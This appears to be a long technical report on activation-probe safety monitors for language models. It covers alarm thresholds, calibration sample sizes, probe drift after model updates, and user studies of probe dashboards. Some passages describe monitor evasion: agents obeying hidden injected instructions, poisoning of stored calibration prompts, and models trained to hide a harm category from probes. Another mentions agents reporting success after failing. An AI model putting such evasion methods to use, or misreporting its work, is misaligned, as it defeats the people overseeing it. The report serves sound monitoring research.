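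Adding activations helped in two tasks, detecting high-stakes messages and detecting refusals. At the 5% threshold, a text-only monitor detected 37.7% of high-stakes messages, compared with 64.2% after Gao added activations, but the text-only monitor was only a simple one based on words. For refusals, the detection rate rose from 61.3% to 71.9%.

On AgentDojo, a monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the hidden instruction at least once. This is partly because the AUROC measures how well the monitor ranks single attempts, while the detection rate counts cases of ten attempts. A threshold for cases has to be stricter because any of the harmless attempts can cause a false alarm.

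Results on AgentDojo also show that a carefully chosen threshold can fail on new cases. A threshold set for a 10% false-alarm rate flagged 18.7% of harmless units with the last-token probe and 20.0% with the monitor that combined activations and text. If the harmless cases used to set the threshold had come from the same distribution as those in the test, the chance of so many false alarms from the last-token probe would have been less than 0.2%. The text-only monitor also reached 20.0%, so the cause was probably a difference between the two sets of tasks rather than a problem specific to activations.

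An average false-alarm rate can also hide where the alarms are concentrated. At the 5% threshold, the text-only monitor flagged 2.7% of harmless AgentDojo cases overall but 14.3% of those that involved the workplace chat program Slack. All of its false alarms came from Slack cases, as did every correct detection by any of the main monitors.

Gao treats ten attempts as one unit, which suits a system that may retry a task, but most agents run a task once. Grouping attempts also lets one case produce both a false alarm and a detection if the agent resists the hidden instruction in some attempts and obeys it in others. Agents did both in 31 of the 82 cases. When Gao recalculated the results for single attempts, the combined monitor's detection rate at the 10% threshold ranged from 0% to 96%, depending on which attempt he used.

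The samples are also small. Gao planned for at least 40 harmful AgentDojo cases but got 38. Detecting none of them is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. The four tasks were not a random sample of uses for probes, so the audit can't show how often probe alarms fail in general.

Another experiment shows that improving the AUROC can be the wrong goal. Gao trained a refusal monitor specifically for low false-positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% threshold rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. Applying the same idea to the 5% threshold lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%. Gao tried this after seeing the test results, so the experiment illustrates the point but does not validate the training method.

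### Why 59 harmless cases are the minimum

In the web-task test, Gao could not set a threshold because the data for choosing one included only 23 independent types of harmless task. Limiting the false-alarm rate to 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59.

The number follows from a short calculation. A developer scores m harmless cases and, to be as strict as the data allow, sets the threshold at the highest score, so that only a score above it raises an alarm. This threshold is too low if more than 5% of all harmless cases would score above it. That can happen only if none of the m cases came from the top 5% of harmless scores. Each case has a 95% chance of falling outside the top 5%, so the chance that all m do is 0.95^m. For 95% confidence, this has to be at most 0.05:

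0.95^m ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4.

With 58 cases, the threshold has a 5.1% chance of being too low, and with 59 the chance is 4.8%. For a 10% limit, the same calculation gives a minimum of 29 cases. Gao notes that such minimum sample sizes predate language models, and cites work on Neyman–Pearson classification, in which the developer caps the false-positive rate and then looks for the best detection under that cap. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) provides algorithms for it.

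Rare events need much stricter limits on the false-positive rate, and testing a stricter limit takes more harmless cases. The minimum is 299 cases for a 1% limit, 2,995 for a 0.1% limit, and about 37,000 for the 0.008% limit that would make half the alarms true in the opening example.

Using more cases than the minimum allows a lower threshold, which improves detection. Gao could use the second-highest score as the threshold for the 5% limit with 100 harmless AgentDojo cases, and the twelfth-highest with 372 refusal cases. The calculation doesn't predict how many harmful cases will score above the threshold.

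The guarantee holds only if the harmless cases are independent and come from the same distribution as the traffic the monitor will run on. Ten attempts at one task count as one case. The web-task test produced 2,237 readings, but many came from successive steps in the same few kinds of task. The AgentDojo test met the minimum and still exceeded its 10% limit, because the new cases differed from those used to set the threshold.

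Schirmer and colleagues also describe a weaker guarantee, under which the false-positive rate stays within the limit on average over many possible calibration samples. If k of n harmless cases raise an alarm, their rule for a 5% limit is

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.05.

If no case raises an alarm, 19 cases are enough to guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 5% on average. But a particular sample can be unrepresentative, and with 19 cases there is still a 38% chance that the true rate is above 5%. Schirmer and colleagues suggest the stricter guarantee, which limits this chance, when a single failure would be serious and enough data are available.

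Limits on false alarms can also fail when scores have too few distinct values. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that warns when an agent is likely to fail. In 25 of 48 training runs with thresholds set for a 10% limit, the monitor never raised an alarm on the test data. Many successful agents had received the highest risk level, so any threshold low enough to flag that level would have broken the limit.

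### Choosing a threshold by cost

Whether to limit false alarms to 5% or 1% is a policy choice that should depend on what an alarm triggers. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the source of the high-stakes data in Gao's audit, treats a 1% rate as an acceptable burden on users. At that rate, its probes detected few high-stakes cases on nearly all its datasets. The paper suggests that 20–40% could be reasonable when an alarm only passes the conversation to another automatic check.

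Developers can also weight each kind of error by how bad it is and choose the threshold with the lowest weighted total. Kramár and colleagues did this, giving the false-alarm rate ten times the weight of the miss rate. But because these are rates, the relative weight of a single miss and a single false alarm depends on how common attacks are. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, a million prompts would contain 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless prompts. Missing one more attack would then add as much to the weighted error as about 1,000 more false alarms. A developer who considered a missed attack only ten times as bad as a false alarm would need a much higher threshold.

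### How many alarms people can review

Review time also limits how many alarms a team can handle. If each alarm takes three minutes to review, the 10,079 daily alarms in the opening example take 504 hours, or 63 people working eight hours each. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, seven people can review the 1,080 daily alarms. A cascade like the one tested for Gemini can further reduce the number people review by having a text classifier check uncertain cases first.

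*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI systems that write software, treats review capacity as a factor in choosing the threshold. It warns that if people review every action in the same depth, they will skim, stall the queue or relax the rules as output grows. Lowering the threshold can then mean that people catch fewer harmful cases, even though more of them reach the queue.

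*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who is reliable up to a set number of reviews and less reliable after that. The study did not test real reviewers, so it doesn't show where their reliability starts to drop. Operators would have to measure that, for example by adding cases with known answers to the queue at different times of day.

If review capacity is fixed, the operator can instead review the highest-scoring cases until time runs out. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested this approach with a text-based detector for agents that report success after failing. When reviewers received the highest-scoring 10% of runs, half were real failures, several times the rate for the best language-model judge. The paper recommends using the detector to decide what people should read first, but not letting it act on its own.

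An alarm panel should give its viewers enough information to do these calculations. For the opening example with a 0.1% false-positive rate, and with an invented threshold and staff, it could show the following:

| Item | What the panel shows |
|---|---|
| Alarm unit | One conversation, scored by its highest message |
| Threshold | 0.93, set on 3,000 independent harmless conversations |
| False-positive rate | At most 0.1%, with 95% confidence |
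| Expected false alarms | Up to 1,000 a day |
| Expected true alarms | About 80 a day, if 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the detection rate is 80% |
| Review time needed | 54 hours a day, at three minutes per alarm |
| Review time available | 56 hours a day |

Gao recommends that dashboards report rates for the alarm unit and set no alarm threshold when the data can't support one. In that case, the panel should show that alarms are off, because a viewer could easily mistake zero alarms for good news.

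## Do the readings stay accurate when the model or its use changes?

A developer fits a probe's weights and threshold to the activations of one version of one model. After the model undergoes further training, the same prompt produces different activations, but the probe still multiplies them by the old weights and compares the sum with the old threshold.

Suppose a probe's scores for harmless prompts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives a false-positive rate of 1%. If an update adds 1 to every score, harmful and harmless alike, the rate rises to about 9%. The AUROC stays the same because the prompts keep their order. The update also changes the readings on gauges without alarms. If a gauge is full at a score of 4, a message that scored 2 before the update goes from filling half the gauge to filling three quarters.

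### What further training does to a probe

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models and tested them, unchanged, after 12 kinds of model update. After quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, the probes' AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small addition to the weights, it fell by that much in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the model was also quantized.

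New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the concept's direction without erasing it. Across all updates, the original probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 AUROC in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from similar-sounding safe ones.

A probe can also stay accurate after much heavier retraining. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, which had learned only to continue text, then applied them to a chat model and a reasoning model derived from each. The reasoning models had been trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the probes' AUROC changed by no more than 0.027. A rotation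 of 30° alone would leave cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation along the old direction, which can be enough to rank prompts correctly.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos's main test and Duan's most stable probes both used XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words. Tsatsos also chose a good layer for each model, whereas Duan tested the same six layers throughout. But both judge probes mainly by AUROC, which can't show whether the old threshold still works.

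### False alarms at the old threshold

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the false-positive rate directly. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then ran the same prompts through the updated model. They examined 16 updates to open models with up to nine billion parameters. They tested two of the updates on two datasets, which brought the total to 18 tests.

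Most of the first nine tests compared a base model with its chat version. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine. In the worst case, an update to Mistral-7B, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, false alarms would rise from about 10,000 to about 151,000.

The other nine tests covered later updates, mostly new releases of chat models and further stages of their training. The false alarm rate at least doubled in two tests, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between those limits in six. In the test where it fell, an update of Mistral-7B-Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2, false alarms almost disappeared, but the detection rate also dropped from 74% to 37%. A reviewer would have seen fewer alerts and might easily have taken that as an improvement.

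Later updates may be safer, but these tests can't establish that because the first group used raw text and most of the second used each model's chat format. The probe's design also matters. Three of the nine later results changed category when Shire and Kim used the last position of the formatted prompt instead of averaging over the user's message, and chose the layer again.

Even a short fine-tuning run can make a probe's readings less accurate. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on general instructions and on two sets of safety data. On a logarithmic scale, the safety data moved the false-positive rate five to seven times further from its target than the general instructions did over the same number of training steps. The error was largest after 25 steps, the shortest run they tried.

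### Three checks after an update

A developer needs a check that catches these failures without new labelled prompts. Shire and Kim compared three such checks, using 156 combinations of update and layer from the first group. They counted a combination as damaged if the false-positive rate had at least doubled or fallen by at least half.

The ranking check uses Duan's limits: it raises an alarm if the AUROC has fallen by 0.05 or more, or is now below 0.70. The estimated-rate check uses only harmless prompts that the developer has stored. It takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores on the updated model and estimates the false-positive rate at the old threshold T as

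1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. If the threshold is 2.33 and an update moves the mean from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, the estimate rises from 1% to 6.4%. The check then raises an alarm because the rate has more than doubled. The third check, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, looks for any clear difference between the old and new distributions of scores.

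| Check | Prompts needed | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Harmful and harmless, labelled | 1.9% | 0% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | Harmless | 91.8% | 10.2% |
| Any shift in the scores | Harmless | 96.6% | 45.7% |

The ranking check misses nearly all damaged cases because these updates mostly move the scores without reordering them. The general shift check flags too many undamaged cases because it reacts to changes in the middle of the distribution that never bring a harmless prompt near the threshold. Counting how many stored prompts now score above the threshold works about as well as the estimate, catching 93.6% of damaged cases and wrongly flagging 11.4% of the others.

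About two thirds of the combinations in this comparison were damaged. If only one in ten were damaged, half of the estimated-rate check's alarms would be false. That is tolerable, since the developer only has to run one more test after a false alarm.

### Repairing the threshold

If the false-positive rate has moved, the developer can set a new threshold on the same stored prompts. In the first nine tests, this brought the average false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target, but detection did not always return to its earlier level. After the Mistral-7B update with the most false positives, the probe detected 79% of harmful prompts at the old threshold and 35% at the new one, compared with 40% before the update.

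Correcting the threshold with a small reference set is less precise. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) set a threshold on 100 harmless prompts, aiming for a 5% false-positive rate, and got rates between 4% and 9% on new prompts.

Another repair is to translate the new model's activations back into the old model's coordinates. The developer runs unlabelled prompts through both versions and fits a map between the two sets of activations. In one test, Duan found that this repaired all 111 probes that needed it, as measured by AUROC. But when Shire and Kim tried two such maps, the false-positive rate often remained too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5, so developers who use this repair still have to measure that rate.

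The stored prompts also need protection. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score. If an attacker adds ten harmful prompts with very high scores, those prompts fill the whole 1%, and the new threshold is higher than every harmless prompt's score. In Shire and Kim's tests, the probes then detected fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

An attacker who controls the update can do damage that is harder to detect. Shire and Kim trained models to hide one category of harm from the probe. For one of three categories, this worked in three of five attempts without setting off either the ranking check or the estimated-rate check. A test using a small set of labelled harmful prompts from each category exposed the attack, but Shire and Kim designed it after seeing the attack's results.

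### When the same input gives a different reading

Readings can change even if nobody updates the model. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor may change the order depending on the batch size, which is the number of requests it handles together.

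In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three open models to classify film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Khatri trained each probe at one batch size and numerical precision, then tested it at others.

When the probes used the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed between two runs. After the model had generated 20 tokens, 2.76% changed. Accuracy changed less, because verdicts that became correct offset some of those that became wrong. If 15 of 1,000 verdicts go from correct to wrong and 12 go from wrong to correct, accuracy falls by only 0.3 percentage points, although 27 verdicts have changed. In Khatri's tests, the share of verdicts that changed was two to nine times the change in accuracy. The ranking of cases was stable, with the AUROC moving by at most 0.0005.

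Most of the changed verdicts came from differences in the generated text. When two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, rounding sometimes changes which one the model picks, and the reply then continues differently. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing the batch size led to different tokens at position 20 in a quarter of cases. Where the replies had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts at that position changed, compared with 0.15% where they had matched. With 32-bit numbers, changing only the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

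A user who repeats a message and sees the gauge flip should first check whether the input was the same. When a question is asked twice in one conversation, the input is different the second time because the activation also reflects the earlier turns. If the gauge measures the chatbot's reply, the two replies probably differ, especially since many chatbots choose their words partly at random. If all the text is identical, the reading was probably close to the threshold, and the flip is not evidence that the model has changed its assessment.

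Khatri tested fairly easy tasks and used small batches. He expects safety probes with strict thresholds to be more sensitive, so operators should measure how often their own verdicts change. Operators can also save the generated text and rerun it through the model under fixed settings before a reviewer relies on the reading.

### One probe for several models

Fitting a new probe to every model takes labelled data each time. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid this by describing each activation through its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples, called anchors. For an activation u and an anchor's activation v, they calculate the angle

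arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)).

Suppose an activation is (1, 0) in one model, and the activations of two anchors are (1, 1) and (0, 1). The angles between the activation and the anchors are 45° and 90°. In a second model that rotates everything by a quarter turn, the three activations become (0, 1), (−1, 1) and (−1, 0). An ordinary probe that outputs the first coordinate would give 1 in the first model and 0 in the second, but the angles don't change. A probe trained on the angles can therefore work in both models.

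Real models differ by more than a rotation, and they may have different numbers of layers. Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one long list before measuring the angles, so a developer doesn't have to match layers between models. They used 300 or 600 anchors, and to move the probe to a new model, they only had to run that model once on the anchors, without labels.

On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the AUROC above chance (0.5) that a similar probe achieved on the model it was trained on. For unsafe replies to prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, the AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864, so the probe kept 81% of the original AUROC above chance. On the Toxic-chat dataset, it kept 90%. For predicting whether a model would solve a maths problem, the transferred probes reached an AUROC of 0.780, about the same as ordinary probes trained on each target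 model.

Some transfers failed completely. On the maths problems, the transferred probe chosen for GPT-OSS-20B had an AUROC of 0.524, close to guessing, although a probe trained on that model reached 0.787. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, every probe transferred to Llama-3.2-3B performed near chance. In both cases the model's activations contained the information, but the transferred probe could not extract it. A developer can detect such a failure only with labelled cases from the new model.

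The method also helps when a single model changes. After Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on refusals, ordinary probes lost 0.048 to 0.081 of their AUROC on XSTest, and anchored probes lost 0.001 to 0.012. On the 3B model, ordinary probes lost 0.080 to 0.098 and anchored probes lost 0.033 to 0.042. Ordinary probes did much worse here than in Tsatsos's tests on the same prompts, and the reason is unclear. These figures again measure only ranking, so an anchored probe's threshold still needs to be rechecked after each update.

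### A maintenance routine

For every reading, the operator should log the exact versions of the model and probe, the layer and tokens used, the threshold, and the date of the last test. The operator should also log the chat format and default system prompt, since three of the updates in Shire and Kim's second group changed the text around the user's message. With the raw score, numerical precision and batch size also recorded, the operator can tell a real change from a flip in a reading whose score was close to the threshold.

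At each update, the developer should run the stored harmless prompts through the new model and count how many score above the threshold. The developer should also run labelled harmful prompts from every monitored category to check that the probes still detect them. A developer with many probes can start with the ones most likely to fail, which in Duan's tests were those for personal information.

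A model's use can change while the model stays the same. Customers may start pasting in whole code repositories, for example, and some probes fail on very long inputs. The old harmless prompts then no longer represent the traffic, so the developer has to collect new ones.

A gauge should show "not validated" whenever the available tests don't cover the current model and use:

| Event | Test needed | Display until the test is passed |
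|---|---|---|
| New weights, chat format or system prompt | False-positive rate on stored harmless prompts, detection rate on labelled harmful ones | "Not validated" |
| Quantization or new serving settings | Spot check of both rates, and a comparison of individual verdicts | The number, with the date of the last full test |
| New kind of user or input | Both rates on prompts from the new traffic | "Not validated" for that traffic |
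| Probe transferred from another model | Labelled cases from the new model | "Not validated" |
| Invalid numbers in the activations | Repair of the numerical settings, then a full test | "Not validated" |

The last row describes a failure that occurred when Khatri ran Gemma-3-4B in a 16-bit format that could not hold its largest activations. Every value at three of the four layers he recorded became "not a number" (NaN). In standard computer arithmetic, testing whether NaN is above a threshold always returns false, so a monitor without a separate check for NaN would never raise an alarm.

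## Do people who see the readings understand the model better?

The best evidence that people learn from a probe dashboard comes from a 2026 experiment with 246 participants, but the researchers scored their answers against the same readings the dashboard displayed. Two earlier experiments found that people liked seeing readings. Neither tested whether the readings made people's expectations of the model more accurate.

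### TalkTuner's estimates of its users

The first experiment, in 2024, tested TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows a chatbot's estimates of its user's attributes, such as age. Each estimate starts as "unknown". As the conversation continues, the dashboard shows the most likely category for each attribute, such as "older adult", and the probe's confidence as a percentage. Users can set a category to 0% or 100% and have the chatbot answer again.

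Chen and colleagues found no suitable set of real conversations with labelled users, so they used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to generate 13,900 conversations with imaginary users. GPT-4's guesses from the text matched the assigned labels for 88% of ages, 93% of genders and 95% of socioeconomic statuses. The team dropped a non-binary category, partly because the data and the probes conflated gender identity with sexual orientation.

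TalkTuner's reading probes and control probes use different activations. For a reading, the program adds "I think the gender of this user is" after the user's last message and takes the activation at the final token. The control probes, which supply the steering directions, use the activation at the final token of the user's message, where the model is preparing to answer a request.

To test steering, the team wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style hair for a formal event. The chatbot answered each question twice, with the attribute pushed in opposite directions. GPT-4 then had to identify which answer was meant for which group, and guessing would be right half the time.

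| Attribute | Reading probe, accuracy | Control probe, accuracy | Reading probe, steering success | Control probe, steering success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

The control probes were better at steering the model on all four attributes but slightly worse at reading them. With only 30 questions, the difference in steering for socioeconomic status is a single answer.

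The probes' high accuracies are weaker evidence of a user model than they appear. Chen and colleagues took the rise in accuracy in deeper layers as a sign that the probes were detecting more than the wording of the conversation. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this on the same synthetic conversations. A classifier that used only short sequences of words and letters, with no language model, predicted every attribute almost as well as the probes did. The paper concludes that the published accuracies can't establish a user model, though the language model may still have one.

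The steering results are better evidence, because changing the activations changed the answers. In one case, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the team lowered the model's representation of the user's socioeconomic status, the chatbot claimed that there were no direct flights. This shows that the model can act on such a representation, but the reading probe may still measure something other than what the model acts on in an ordinary conversation.

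### What TalkTuner's users noticed

Nineteen people used TalkTuner to plan a party outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. They worked first with a plain chatbot, then with the dashboard, then with the dashboard and its controls. Sixteen were students or researchers, and most had a background in science or technology.

After six turns of conversation, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. The team could not check the reading for socioeconomic status because it had not asked participants about theirs. All 19 participants were adults with at least a college degree, and 11 were women, so a dashboard that always showed "adult", "college" and "female" would have been right about 86% of the time, assuming nobody was over 64. The comparison is rough because some conversations ended before the sixth turn, but the 78% figure is little evidence that the probes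 could distinguish between these participants.

Accuracy averaged 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women over all turns. It rose as conversations with men went on but improved much less with women. Six women had conversations of more than four turns, and the probes misclassified three of them. The dashboard showed two as men with "some schooling", one who had asked for camping ideas and one who had written that she didn't own any dresses. It changed the third to male after she mentioned that she enjoyed outdoor activities. Chen and colleagues warn that the sample is small and the gap may not be statistically significant.

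A reading that is wrong about the user can still correctly show how the model has classified them. One man asked what to wear to a party, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. The dashboard showed that it had classified him as female. This reading counts as an error in the accuracy figures, but it explained the suggestions. The researchers saw similar cases several times. The 78% therefore measures how well the readings matched the participants, not how well they matched the model's classifications of them.

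Nearly half of the participants identified biased answers, often by changing a setting and comparing the results. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, lowered the socioeconomic status, and got an eight-day trip. Another noticed that answers became much shorter after changes to education or status. Three people got longer and more detailed answers with the gender set to male. The researchers had not anticipated some of these biases.

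However, those answers came from a steered model. Pinning an attribute shifts the activations by a fixed amount that the designers chose, and an ordinary conversation may shift them less. Real users from the same group may therefore see a smaller difference in treatment than the controls produce, so a developer would have to confirm each bias with unsteered conversations.

Five participants found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot infer their demographics, and seven worried about privacy, including the use of such inferences for advertising. Six said the display could be uncomfortable, particularly when it was wrong. One pointed out that a person with a low income might not enjoy having to select "low" by hand. Another still preferred to see and adjust the user model, because it would otherwise be there but hidden.

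Trust went up or down depending on what the dashboard showed. Ten participants linked their trust to the accuracy of the readings, and trusted the chatbot more when the readings about them were right. Participants who found stereotyped answers often trusted it less. A woman who got better answers after setting her gender to male said it felt as if the chatbot had been filtering what it told her.

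Participants were keen to see the user model in future (6.11 out of 7 on average) and significantly more willing to use the full dashboard than the plain chatbot. But they filled in questionnaires only after using the plain version and the version with controls, so their preference may be due more to the controls than to the readings.

Seven people said the dashboard made the chatbot more transparent, and eight were surprised that the chatbot had a user model or that the model was so accurate. They learned something about the chatbot, but Chen and colleagues never asked them to predict what it would do, so the study can't show whether their expectations became more accurate.

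### Predicted traits before a chat

A 2025 MIT experiment by Karny and colleagues tested a display that showed a model of the chatbot instead of a model of the user. Eighty people recruited online each wrote a system prompt for a chatbot that would offer emotional support in difficult times. Participants then predicted how strongly the chatbot would show each of eight paired traits. Next, 42 saw a chart of the probe's readings for their prompt, while the other 38 saw only a list of the traits with definitions. Everyone had ten minutes to chat and could revise their prompt.

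The participants' predictions differed significantly from the readings for 11 of 15 traits. (The pairs make 16 traits, but no chatbot had a reading above zero for "toxic".) They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest, factual and funny than the readings indicated, and less sycophantic, formal and serious. In MIT's *3 Questions* (2026), an interview about the work, team leader Pat Pataranutaporn says that people "incorrectly predicted" their chatbot's personality on those 11 traits.

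The experiment shows only that people disagreed with the probe, because nobody rated the chatbots' replies to find out who was right. "Honest" and "sycophantic" are also opposite ends of one score, so overestimating one will usually mean underestimating the other. The scores for sycophancy and hallucination had been among the least reliable in the team's own tests.

Part of the disagreement may come from the scale. A full wedge on the chart corresponds to the most extreme prompt that Claude had written for that trait, and participants had not seen the chart when they made their predictions. Suppose someone expects a clearly empathetic chatbot and answers 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 is neutral, which converts to 0.6. If the probe gives 0.3, the prediction counts as too high, even if any reader would call the replies clearly empathetic. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that the coarse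 scale may have made predictions look more extreme than they were.

Participants were much better at judging relative levels. Their predictions correlated with the readings for all 15 traits, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. People who predicted more empathy tended to have written prompts with higher empathy readings.

Everyone made their predictions before seeing the chart, so these figures also can't show whether it helps. The evidence on that comes from what people did and reported after they saw it.

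After the chat, people who had seen the chart rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for the others (p = .042). But the chart group had started out slightly, though not significantly, more trusting, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .437). The team made seven such comparisons of the groups' final answers or changes. If all seven were independent and the chart had no effect, there would be a 30% chance of at least one significant result. The comparisons are related, so the true figure is probably lower, but the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

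The chart had no measurable effect on the chatbots people made. Both groups wrote about 1.6 prompts per person, and the final prompts had similar readings for every trait. The groups were also equally confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Yet people rated the chart as very helpful (5.98 out of 7) and wanted to use it again (6.05).

Karny and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy, since most reasonable prompts for a supportive chatbot will produce an acceptable one. Both groups rated their satisfaction with the character they had made at about 6 out of 7, which fits this explanation, because people who like their chatbot have little reason to act on a chart. The team also suspects that one short session was not enough to learn how to use the chart. In the interview, Pataranutaporn concludes that "transparency alone is not enough".

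One participant described using the chart to detect a problem. This person had asked for truth and honesty in the prompt, saw on the chart that the model gave these little priority, and then received false information from the chatbot. A single comment can't show how often the chart helps in this way.

### Readings after every turn

The 2026 MIT experiment was larger and asked people to judge the chatbot while they could see the readings. Karny and colleagues recruited 246 people for two sessions each. Nobody saw readings in the first session. In the second, 81 people again saw none, 85 saw a fixed chart calculated from the system prompt, and 80 saw the full interface, which updated after every message and included a history panel and notices.

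In each session, participants read the chatbot's system prompt and rated the six paired traits from −10 to +10. They then chatted for ten minutes and rated the traits again. One session used an obedient assistant, the other used a bold character willing to role-play as anyone, and the order varied between participants.

The team rescaled the ratings to run from −1 to 1 and calculated each person's error as

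√(average of (rating − reading)²),

where the average covers the six traits. Someone who is 0.5 away from the reading on three traits and matches it on the other three has an error of about 0.35.

In the first session, people's ratings were further from the readings after a ten-minute chat than before it. The average error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing character. Karny and colleagues take this as evidence that a chatbot's text gives users a poor idea of its internal state. But the result would be the same if the readings were a poor guide to the chatbot's behaviour.

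In the second session, people with either display made smaller errors than people without one. For ratings made before the chat, their average error was 0.49 standard deviations smaller (d = −0.49). The main outcome compared ratings made after the chat with the average reading over the conversation, and on this their average error was 0.36 standard deviations smaller (d = −0.36, p = .008). If errors follow a bell curve, the average person with a display did better on the main outcome than about 64% of the people without one.

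The updating display did better than the fixed chart on the main outcome (d = −0.32, p = .037). Together, the two figures imply effects of roughly −0.2 for the fixed chart and −0.5 for the updating display, compared with no display. The updating display had no significant advantage when the team compared ratings with the final reading instead of the average. Both displays helped mainly with the role-playing character, whose traits shifted more from message to message.

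The team tested the updating display as a whole, so the experiment can't show whether the chart, the history panel or the notices caused the difference. People consulted the updating display more often than the fixed chart, but rated the fixed chart as clearer.

Seeing the readings may also have kept people from becoming overconfident. People who never saw a display rated their own ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale at the end of the study than at the start (p = .046), and their trust 0.27 points higher (p = .014). People who saw a display showed no significant increase in either rating. This evidence is limited because a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another don't establish that the groups differ, and Karny and colleagues report no direct comparison of the changes. The p-value for predictive ability is also only just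 below the usual limit of .05.

### What counted as the true answer

The "true answer" in the 2026 experiment was the probe's own reading, which people in the display groups could see. Before the chat, the chart was next to the rating form, so participants could lower their error simply by copying the readings into the form. Karny and colleagues describe this pre-chat part mainly as a check that people understood the chart.

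They argue that participants couldn't simply copy the main outcome from the display, because they had to judge the whole conversation and no single chart showed its average. That does take more than copying, but the history panel plotted every earlier reading for the selected trait, so a person could estimate the average from the dots without forming any view of how the chatbot had behaved. People with the updating display also reported referring to it more when making their final ratings than people with the fixed chart did (d = 0.46).

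A display can also reduce the error just by showing people the scale. Suppose the readings are 0.3 toward empathetic and 0.3 toward respectful. Someone without a display thinks the chatbot is very empathetic and very respectful, rates it 0.9 on both, and has an error of 0.6 on each trait. Someone with a display has the same opinion but sees that the wedges are short, rates it 0.4 on both, and has an error of only 0.1. The experiment would need another measure, such as whether people ranked conversations in the right order, to distinguish knowledge of the scale from knowledge of the chatbot.

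The problem is clearest in the case of one participant with the updating display, who asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and becoming an audiobook narrator. The participant decided to ignore the display and judge from the text, called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible empathy rating. But the display's empathy reading was negative on every turn, averaging −0.38. Karny and colleagues present this as a large error by the participant, though they note that the replies read as supportive on the surface. If most readers would agree that the replies were kind, the empathy reading might be wrong instead.

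In another case, the text and the readings agreed. A participant with the fixed chart asked the assistant whether it was wise to put the maximum into a retirement account. The empathy reading fell to −0.65 and stayed low, while the chart still showed its slightly positive starting value. The participant found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −0.7, much closer to the later readings than to the value on the chart.

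A third participant, whose conversation moved from politics to retirement savings, also saw mostly negative empathy readings. All three participants were asking for information or practical advice. The empathy direction may respond partly to the subject of the conversation. Alternatively, negative readings may be normal for practical answers, since the interface's zero point does not mark a neutral level of empathy. Three conversations are too few to tell which explanation is right.

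The team's earlier validation doesn't provide an independent standard for judging participants' answers, because it compared the readings with the trait levels requested in synthetic prompts. A better test would compare participants' answers with ratings of the transcripts by people who had not seen the readings. Researchers could also ask participants to predict which of two replies the chatbot will give next. If people with a dashboard did better on either test than people without one, that would show that they understood the chatbot better, as well as being able to read the dashboard.

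### Why trust and understanding can diverge

The three experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

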